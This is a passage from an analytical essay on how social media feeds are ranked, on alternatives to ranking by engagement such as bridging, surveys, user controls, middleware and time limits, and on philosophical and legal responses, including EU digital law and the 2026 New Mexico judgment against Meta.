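X uses the same idea in Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to misleading posts. KGI gives two examples from smaller platforms. Sparkable, a non-profit, promotes posts that appeal to users who have disagreed about other things. Dailymotion, a video site, announced in 2023 that it would mix in videos with strong or different opinions on subjects the viewer already enjoys.

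Bridging still steers people, but towards whatever the chosen groups can already agree on. A just cause may begin with the support of only one group, and in 1850 this rule would have kept most abolitionist writing out of American feeds. The choice of groups also matters. A pacifist or a monk may find that neither the average Democrat nor the average Republican represents their views. The evidence for bridging on its own is weak, because the ranker that applied it most directly had no detectable effect on polarisation. Errors in the language model's predictions could partly explain that result, since the team didn't systematically check them against the views of real partisans.

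### Asking people what they want

A company can also ask people about the items it shows them. Few will answer, so it trains a model to predict how the rest would have answered and adds the prediction to each item's score. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos, based on a survey about people's interests. Meta reports that engagement, retention and satisfaction rose.

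If so, Meta gave up nothing by making the change, which is also a reason for caution. A company that uses A/B tests on engagement to judge survey questions will tend to keep the questions that raise engagement. Martin is interested in clips of friends cooking, so asking whether they interest him would bring him more of them. Asking him the next morning whether he was glad he watched might bring him fewer, and the company decides which question to ask. According to KGI, few platforms use surveys for ranking.

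People can describe a whole feed instead of rating single videos, but they tend to leave out things that matter to them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an interview meant to draw out what they omit. All 400 participants first wrote a description of a feed they would like. Half of them then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover and the kinds of post they wanted or wanted to avoid. The other half wrote a second description with fuller instructions. Software built a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky for each description, and participants compared their two feeds without knowing which was which.

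Of the participants who were interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the feed based on their first description, and 23% were neutral. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in the other. Fuller written instructions made no significant difference, so the questioning itself seems to have helped. But both feeds came from the participants' own words, so the study doesn't show that people prefer such a feed to the one a platform gives them. Participants also judged only 20 posts from each feed, in one sitting.

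Interviews give users much more say over what a feed is for than surveys do, because they start from the user's purpose. Martin could ask for a feed that helps him find things to do in his new city. The interviewer still has some influence through the options it suggests, and the answers can define a person's tastes too narrowly. Some participants found their interview feed extremely repetitive. Interviewed participants also rated posts in both feeds more harshly, perhaps because the questions had made them think harder about what they wanted.

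### Settings that people can read

Most platforms have buttons such as "not interested". *CTRL-Rec* (2025) cites research showing that people rarely use the existing controls and that the controls often don't work. It proposes letting people steer their feeds with requests in plain language. A participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found that the "not interested" button removed closely related posts but not somewhat related ones, so she pressed it less often.

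Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page goes further. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLEAR* how Meta built it. A language model turns a user's recent activity into a list of interests such as "painting", and the software drops any interest supported by fewer than three past actions. Users can delete an interest or type in a new one, and the system's later guesses can't override these changes. When 393 users checked their lists, they called about 88.5% of the entries accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed without being interested, the kind of mistake we would expect from Sen's argument.

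The edits affect what people see, but adding an interest works more reliably than deleting one. On average, people received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of these matches were due to chance, but turning off the system that delivers these videos lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points in a randomised test. An extra filter cut the same-day return of deleted topics by 11.8%, so some still came back.

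Videos that matched a declared interest got more likes than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but people spent 10% less time on each. The comparison wasn't randomised, but if the result holds, a company that honours these requests loses some viewing time, and one that ranks mainly by viewing time will be tempted to honour them less. The page also lets people change only the topics, so Martin can delete "friends cooking" but can't tell the app to stop maximising how long he watches.

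Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, designed settings that come closer to this. Their mock-up of TikTok had sliders for how much the feed should rely on a person's clicks, searches, friends, demographics or declared interests, and labels showing which of these had led to each video being recommended. Martin could give his clicks less influence and his declared interests more. The 19 people who tried it generally welcomed the extra control, but interviews about a mock-up can't show how many would still use the sliders a month later.

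Volunteers in such studies are also more attentive than most users. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, the researchers excluded 44 of their 146 participants for failing an attention check. A platform has to serve inattentive users too, and they may be the least likely to open a settings page. Others will open it and not know what to change, since, as *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out, someone may feel that a feed is wrong without being able to say how.

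How people use a setting is hard to interpret. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a small trial in which people could choose a more varied ranking. The click rate was 62.07% with that ranking and 65.37% with the standard one, and the researchers concluded that people prefer ordinary personalisation by default. But click rates aren't enough to establish this, because some people choose a varied feed to click less on what usually tempts them.

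### Letting somebody else do the ranking

Bluesky lets outsiders supply the ranking, an arrangement known as middleware. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes how it works. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server run by the feed's creator. The server returns an ordered list of posts, which Bluesky displays. Bluesky places no limits on what the list contains. By early 2026, people could choose from tens of thousands of these feeds.

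Paper Skygest shows researchers the posts about academic papers from accounts they follow, newest first. It has about 1,000 users a day, none of them paid to take part. Of the users who got past the first five visits, roughly half hardly came back after the first week, but the rest used it almost as much 16 weeks after their first visit as in their second week. Users praised it in public posts, and one wrote that it had made Bluesky useful again for following research, after weeks of politics in the main feed. But these users had sought the feed out, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about people who never look for one.

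Middleware makes a feed easier to leave, though the maker of the next one can be as manipulative as any platform. The students who wanted TikTok gone from their campus stayed on it because their friends were there. On Bluesky, a person can drop a ranking they dislike and keep their friends. This brings them closer to the freedom to be off that Frischmann and Selinger want, but only from the ranking. Middleware also allows many small experiments in living, as Mill hoped, because one person can build an odd feed and others can see how it goes. A platform funded by advertising has little reason to offer middleware unprompted, because it would have to give up its main way of keeping people watching.

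### Reminders and limits

None of these alternatives guarantees that Martin will watch less. Friction is meant to reduce viewing directly, by giving people a reason or an occasion to stop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a gentle version that a large Chinese video platform tried in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week, the platform gave these videos a higher score for a random tenth of its users.

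Late-night use went up by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would happily watch. The reminders in effect tested this on late-night users, and the system responded to the results by recommending more celebrity entertainment.

The size of the effect is surprising. Only about 18% of the treated group received a reminder, and the platform boosted it no more than once per person, so the effect on those who saw one must have been very large. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a company could guard against it by keeping people's reactions to reminders out of the training data.

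The time limits in Allcott's experiment worked much better, cutting use by 16%. Participants chose their own limits, and a separate app enforced them, so no recommender could turn them into more viewing. Turning off autoplay also reduced viewing on Netflix. A limit restricts how long people can spend on a feed without changing what the feed is optimised for. It is also the most expensive option for the platform, because it is meant to reduce the viewing that the platform earns money from.

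### Whose idea of good?

Calling a ranker "prosocial" is a judgement about what is good for other people. One ranker's designers chose to give hostility half as much weight as constructive qualities. They also planned to reward nuance, but dropped the idea when they found that their measure of it mostly rewarded long comments. Part of the fall in polarisation came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they want to make conflict constructive, not get rid of it, but some users would reject that aim too.

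Designers can at least make such judgements openly. In value-sensitive design, they try to do this by identifying the values a system affects and then choosing features and measures to support them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray and colleagues, lists more than 30 values, from privacy and entertainment to tradition and duty. The list draws on earlier lists and on a workshop with about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society. Nearly all the participants worked in the United States, so Stray and colleagues added ideas from African philosophy and feminist ethics, and they don't present the list as universal. The list makes it harder to overlook a value, but designers still have to decide how much privacy to give up for usefulness and whose tradition to honour.

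Letting users choose is enough for some aims. If the only question is whether Martin would be better off with fewer cooking clips, he can answer it himself, and a company that asks him and does as he says isn't imposing anything. Polarisation is different because one person's hostility affects other people. The angriest users are probably the least likely to choose an optional calmer feed. If the calmer feed is the default, it reaches them, but only because they haven't opted out. A platform that wants to reduce hostility therefore has to defend steering people who never asked for it, perhaps by pointing to the harm they do to others.

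Settings also do little for people who never change them. Responses to Apple's question about tracking showed that leaving a default alone is very weak evidence of agreement, and this is as true of a bridging feed as of one ranked by viewing time. So offering good settings, which can free the people who use them, doesn't justify what the default feed does to everyone else.

A company could follow Apple's example and ask every new user what the feed should aim at, with no answer preselected. Martin might pick "help me find things to do", and the app could ask again after a few months in case he had changed his mind. The company would still write the options, and people in a hurry would tap the first one. But the company would at least know what users had said they wanted, and users could hold it to their answers.

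## Who may decide what a feed aims at?

A company that asked Martin what his feed should aim at would still write the options, pick the default and decide how long to keep asking. Some philosophers object to that power even if the company never manipulates him. By December 2026, legislators and courts in several countries had started to limit this power, though mostly for children.

### From one user to all of them

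Claire Benn and Seth Lazar distinguish two kinds of criticism of systems that use people's data to influence them. Interactional criticisms concern what a company does to one person, while structural criticisms concern who ends up with power, knowledge and money after billions of such interactions. Benn and Lazar argue that complaints about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are all stronger in their structural form.

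A company that wants to guess people's sexuality from the music they play and the sites they visit may need data from only a fifth of the population to train its model. It can then make guesses about everyone else from details they can't help revealing online, such as the kind of device they use. Someone who refuses to share more than this gains almost no privacy by refusing, so if she eventually agrees, her agreement is poor evidence that she accepts the practice. Benn and Lazar conclude that societies have to decide together what companies may do with such data.

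The complaint about exploitation is stronger when we consider users as a group. One person's data is nearly worthless, so a free app seems a fair price for it. Benn and Lazar imagine a collector who buys a masterpiece as millions of jigsaw pieces, many of them duplicates, from owners who don't know what the whole picture is worth. No seller loses much, and the collector has to pay to put the puzzle together, but the sellers have collectively given up something very valuable. What platform users collectively give up includes knowledge of how whole populations behave and the power to act on it. If they could bargain as a group, they would surely ask for more than a free app.

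Benn and Lazar doubt that targeted advertising has much effect on most individuals. They worry more about stochastic manipulation, whose effects show up across a group.

### Half a per cent of a million voters

Suppose a million people vote, and candidate A is on course to beat candidate B by 502,000 votes to 498,000. A platform then favours posts that help B, and 5,000 voters (0.5%) switch from A to B, while the rest vote as they would have anyway. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so A's expected lead of 4,000 becomes a 6,000-vote win for B. If the 5,000 had stayed at home instead, B would still have won by 1,000.

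Benn and Lazar don't think the platform has gravely wronged any of these voters. They argue that, at the same odds of success, failing to manipulate someone is nearly as bad as succeeding. So if the platform had gravely wronged the 5,000, it would have wronged everyone else it tried to sway almost as gravely. That seems implausible, since most of them were unlikely to change their minds and didn't. Benn and Lazar infer that an attempt wrongs its target less when it is unlikely to succeed. They object instead that a few people at one company could decide who governs.

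Allcott and colleagues' uncertain estimate of one net vote for every 2,850 advertisements gives a rough idea of whether a shift like this is realistic. At that rate, B would need about 11.4 million advertisements to overturn A's lead, or roughly 11 per voter. The average Facebook user in their control group saw about twice that many political advertisements in a week. But A would advertise too, and the two campaigns would partly cancel each other out. A platform that took sides would be harder to counter than a campaign, because no rival can run an opposing ranking on the same feed.

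None of the experiments on feeds shows that a platform has decided an election. Benn and Lazar claim that automated influence has surely played a significant role in recent political upheaval, which is more than this evidence supports.

They also argue that people's suspicions about feeds do damage even if feeds have little effect. They compare this to living in a country where some citizens might be robots that a central controller can reprogram. Nobody there could debate in good faith, because any opponent might be one of the robots. Platforms could test how strong their influence is, while the public has to guess. This harm comes from what people believe about feeds, so critics who exaggerate the power of algorithms make it worse.

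### Power that nobody has to use

Political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) hold that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, give the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody interferes with her, but her vote still depends on his goodwill. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's terms, she is free only if interference is "robustly" absent, meaning it would stay absent even if her husband turned hostile.

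X has more than once reduced how much a reply counts in its ranking. Suppose a potter sells bowls through her posts and has built an audience by answering questions. She could lose many of her customers because of a change like this, and she would have no say in it. She may do well for years, but only as long as the company's choices happen to suit her.

Martin's position is less clear. The company can't stop him ringing his sister, and its power to decide which clips come first is not obviously different from a baker's power to choose what goes in the shop window. The republican complaint is strongest where people depend on a ranking for something important, such as their income or their news before an election, and would lose a lot by leaving.

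Rubel and his co-authors think that freedom requires both autonomy and protection from other people's power. A rich Russian businessman can buy a football club, but his safety depends on staying in favour with the government. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled a large share of Russia's oil, spent nearly a decade in prison after a power struggle with the government. A rich addict with no master still lacks autonomy. On this view, the potter and Martin can both complain about a loss of freedom, and a law that helped one of them might do nothing for the other.

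The philosopher Thomas Christiano also argues that targeted messages can undermine political equality. Some people can afford to target messages at others and know enough to resist such messages themselves, while others can do neither. The first group would have more influence over elections than the second, even if feeds pushed as many voters to the left as to the right. The size of this inequality is uncertain.

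In later work, Lazar argues that we should ask what purpose power over people serves, how its holders use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. A feed that makes its users happy may serve a good purpose and still be controlled by the wrong people. Lazar also argues that the powerful owe the community enough explanation for it to judge whether they are using their power legitimately. X partly did this when it published its weights, but it can stop publishing them at any time.

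### Would public control be any better?

Defenders of private ranking can accept much of this and still prefer companies to governments. A government that set the aim of every feed could use it to bury its critics, and it also has police and prisons. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts, after politicians there accused the companies of bias against conservatives. Benn and Lazar themselves think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even less attractive than leaving it with technology companies.

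Companies can also lose their users. Facebook was once the dominant social network, but the Pew Research Center found that by 2024 only 20% of American teenagers used it every day, compared with 57% for TikTok and 73% for YouTube. Having several companies with different aims also leaves more room for different ways of living than one official standard would.

Competition doesn't necessarily improve feeds, though. In 2026 a judge in New Mexico declined to make Meta give up autoplay and endless scrolling, partly because its rivals would have kept them, which might have hurt Meta too much. If the judge was right, a company that makes its feed easier to leave puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Users can also find it hard to leave a platform, like the students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else did. Custom feeds like Bluesky's reduce that difficulty, but few platforms offer them.

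The state can regulate feeds without deciding what they aim at. It can forbid certain methods, require companies to explain their ranking, or give users a way to change it, just as it can require restaurants to keep their kitchens clean without choosing the menu. The laws in force at the end of 2026 mostly take this form.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine their recommendations, and any options users have to change them. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour (profiling).

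Articles 34 and 35 come closer to addressing the structural criticism. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, public debate, children and people's mental well-being, and they list changing a recommender as one of the remedies. The companies write these assessments themselves, but independent auditors check their compliance and approved researchers can ask for data. So the Act gives outsiders some of the knowledge that Benn and Lazar say companies have kept to themselves.

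The European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, has begun to apply them to design. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. It pointed to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. In July it issued preliminary findings about the addictive design of Meta's apps. Both companies can respond before the Commission decides whether they broke the Act.

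Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. But the ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Losing an evening to a feed probably doesn't qualify, and it would be difficult to prove that many such evenings add up to significant harm.

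The European Parliament asked for a law against addictive design in December 2023 (European Parliament, *Digital Fairness Act*), and the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Commission's recent proposal for a KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither proposal was law at the start of December 2026.

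*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains what the proposed act would add to existing EU law. The Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through interface design, but it doesn't apply to other traders or to practices covered by consumer and data-protection law. Article 10 of the proposal would cover every trader with an online interface. It would prohibit designs "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to distort their economic behaviour in some other significant way. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for the most widespread breaches.

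The proposal would also give people an off switch for addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much responsibility with users. This worry is reasonable because people tend to leave default settings alone, so an off switch mainly helps those who already know they want to stop.

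Domínguez de Olazábal also reports the Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or roughly €30 for each of about 450 million people. The estimate covers much besides feeds, including subscriptions and games, and it depends on putting a price on hours people regret, which a value pluralist would question.

Some academics wanted the proposal to address the causes of such designs. Before it appeared, *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argued that manipulative and addictive designs predictably follow from business models that depend on engagement, and that unequal power and information make them easier to impose. Banning particular designs leaves that incentive in place, so a company that can no longer use autoplay still has a reason to look for an equally effective replacement. *Assessing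 the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) found significant advances in the published proposal but questioned its scope, coherence and ability to protect people effectively.

### What a court ordered Meta to change

In the United States, much of the pressure on companies has come from lawsuits. The Los Angeles verdict gave Meta and Google a reason to worry about the thousands of similar claims, but damages don't specify how a company should redesign its product.

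A case in New Mexico went further. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times by misrepresenting or failing to disclose risks to young people. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalties came to $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers harms such as foul water and smoke.

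Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that it had. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state had asked for a 15-year programme, but the judge allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other companies share responsibility. *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) puts the total with earlier penalties at $942 million and Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta earns the total in less than six days. The maximum European fine, which is based on turnover, would be $3.6 billion even if Meta's turnover were no larger than its profit.

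The evidence that Meta's products caused the harm is open to dispute. One expert estimated that a tenth of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem they wouldn't have had without social media. The estimate relied partly on survey data, adjusted for other causes the survey recorded, so it can't rule out causes the survey missed. It also covers social media in general, not Meta's ranking. Meta's experts testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes this harm. The judge found their approach too restrictive and gave weight to the whole body of evidence, including testimony from doctors and teachers.

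Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but not to close or make something else. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as the pollution.

On that basis, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered several changes for users under 18. Meta must stop most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. It must also limit each young user to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day. Only heavy users would reach that limit. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the top 1% by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it.

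Biedscheid did not order Meta to change how it ranks content. Arvind Narayanan had testified for the state that Meta could design its algorithms to aim at something other than engagement, for instance by asking users more often what they truly value or by measuring benefits over a longer period. The judge found the state's requests about algorithms "vague and aspirational" and said that granting them would be like putting the factory in receivership. The order also leaves autoplay and endless scrolling in place, although the judge found that such features make the product "irresistibly compelling" for many people. On excessive use, Biedscheid largely adopted measures that Meta had proposed, so the company did much to decide how its product would change even after losing the case.

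It may be years before anything changes. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the order covers only children in New Mexico, and that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and plans to appeal.

### Is a ranking speech?

Judge Biedscheid gave two legal reasons for leaving the algorithm alone. The first was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops American courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what other people post on it. Biedscheid decided that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from liability for its own design, but probably ruled out orders about how Meta displays posts. The second reason was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

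In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about the Florida and Texas laws, the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority also said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. But it did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

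If companies say that a ranking expresses their own judgement, they have a strong claim to free speech, but they also take on more responsibility for the results. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court used this reasoning to deny TikTok Section 230 protection after its algorithm recommended a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. If companies say instead that the feed just reflects what users do, it is less clear that they are expressing anything.

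X's ranking has elements of both. Its model predicts what each user will do, while its engineers choose the weights and the rules about spam and violence. A rule that hides violent posts plainly expresses a view about content. Weighting a reply as heavily as ten likes is also a value judgement, but its message is hard to identify.

States have tested these limits with laws on feeds for minors. In 2024 California and New York passed laws requiring platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor a feed ranked using data about that minor. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for the time being, because whether a personalised feed counts as speech depends on the facts about each platform. But the court blocked a rule that hid like counts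 from minors by default, because it restricted speech based on its content. Biedscheid ordered almost the same measure in New Mexico, reasoning that like counts have little to do with content.

KANW (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what the state can do to protect children. Free-speech advocates can reply that the same limits would protect users from an attorney general who wanted to change how feeds rank posts for political reasons. The two positions are easier to reconcile on night-time notifications than on ranking, because silencing phones at 10 p.m. doesn't favour one opinion over another.

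### A right to switch ranking off

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A further proposal there would give people a right to opt out of algorithmic feeds, similar to the European requirement to offer a version without profiling. Such a right would not restrict anyone's speech much, and it would give users some choice over what their feed aims at, because they could reject the company's aim.

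The X experiment suggests that opting out may have little effect on people who have used a ranked feed for years, because they still follow the accounts it led them to. Opting out might matter more for new users, but they are the least likely to know what they are opting out of. On a video app like Martin's, where most clips come from strangers, the feed without profiling might be so dull that few people would keep it, and the company has little reason to improve it.

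### How much of this would help Martin?

Martin is an adult, so if he lived in New Mexico, the court's order would give him little more than a monthly banner linking to safety information. Such notices address only the complaint that influence is hidden.

In Europe he could choose a feed without profiling. That feed couldn't respond to his loneliness, so it would largely meet Yeung's objection to nudges that constantly adjust to one person. But the law doesn't require the company to ask him what he wants instead, so Brown could still object that the feed ignores his second-order desires.

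Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act might apply to the original feed. Its test is a design's likely effect on people, not anyone's intent, so a company couldn't avoid it by never looking for the pattern in Martin's evenings. In this respect it is closer to Graff's account, which is based on foreseeable risk, than to Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. The article also covers distortion of "economic behaviour", which, under the Commission's guidance on the existing rules, includes a decision to keep scrolling. A court would still have to decide whether selecting clips counts as designing an interface.

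The proposal offers less protection against targeting based on mood. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option favoured in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising leaves it out. That article would cover minors and the use of sensitive data, such as health data. It might therefore forbid targeting people because they seem depressed but allow targeting them because they seem lonely.

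These rules do even less about domination. They forbid some uses of a company's power and make others easier to see, but the company still chooses the objective and can change it without asking anyone. The European risk assessments require it to consider effects on elections, and the New Mexico order lets university review boards, instead of Meta, decide which researchers may study its platforms. Both give the public a better chance of judging how a company uses its power, which is part of what Lazar asks for, but neither gives people like the potter a say in how much a reply counts in the feed's objective.

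### Why the rules start with children

Children are the easiest group to protect without condescension. Telling an adult that her real self wants less television invites Berlin's objection, but few people think that a 12-year-old should have the last word on her bedtime. Feinberg thought children had a right to an open future because they are still forming their interests, which a feed might narrow. The argument that users have agreed to the service is also weaker for children, who are too young to sign most contracts.

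Meta's own research supports treating teenagers differently. An internal presentation from 2020, quoted by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, described the teenage brain as about 80% mature, with the part responsible for judgement and planning still developing. It also described teenagers' decisions as driven by novelty and reward, which leaves them very vulnerable. Meta can therefore hardly claim that it couldn't have predicted the risk.

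American law also gives states more room to restrict what minors see, but within limits. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

Rules for children work only if platforms know who is a child. Federal privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13, and Biedscheid concluded that the court couldn't order Meta to ask children for personal information, even to check their age. The Digital Fairness Act avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require traders to process extra data to find out who is a minor, but its limits on personalised advertising and pricing for minors apply only where the trader knows a user's age with reasonable certainty. Stricter checks would identify more children but would also make adults prove their age.

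Age is also a crude guide to who needs protection. The participants in Allcott's time-limit experiment were all adults, and many had self-control problems. Stochastic manipulation is mainly a worry about voters, nearly all of whom are adults. In New Mexico, the restrictions on like counts, night-time notifications and hours on Instagram would end when a user turned eighteen, the age at which she could start voting.
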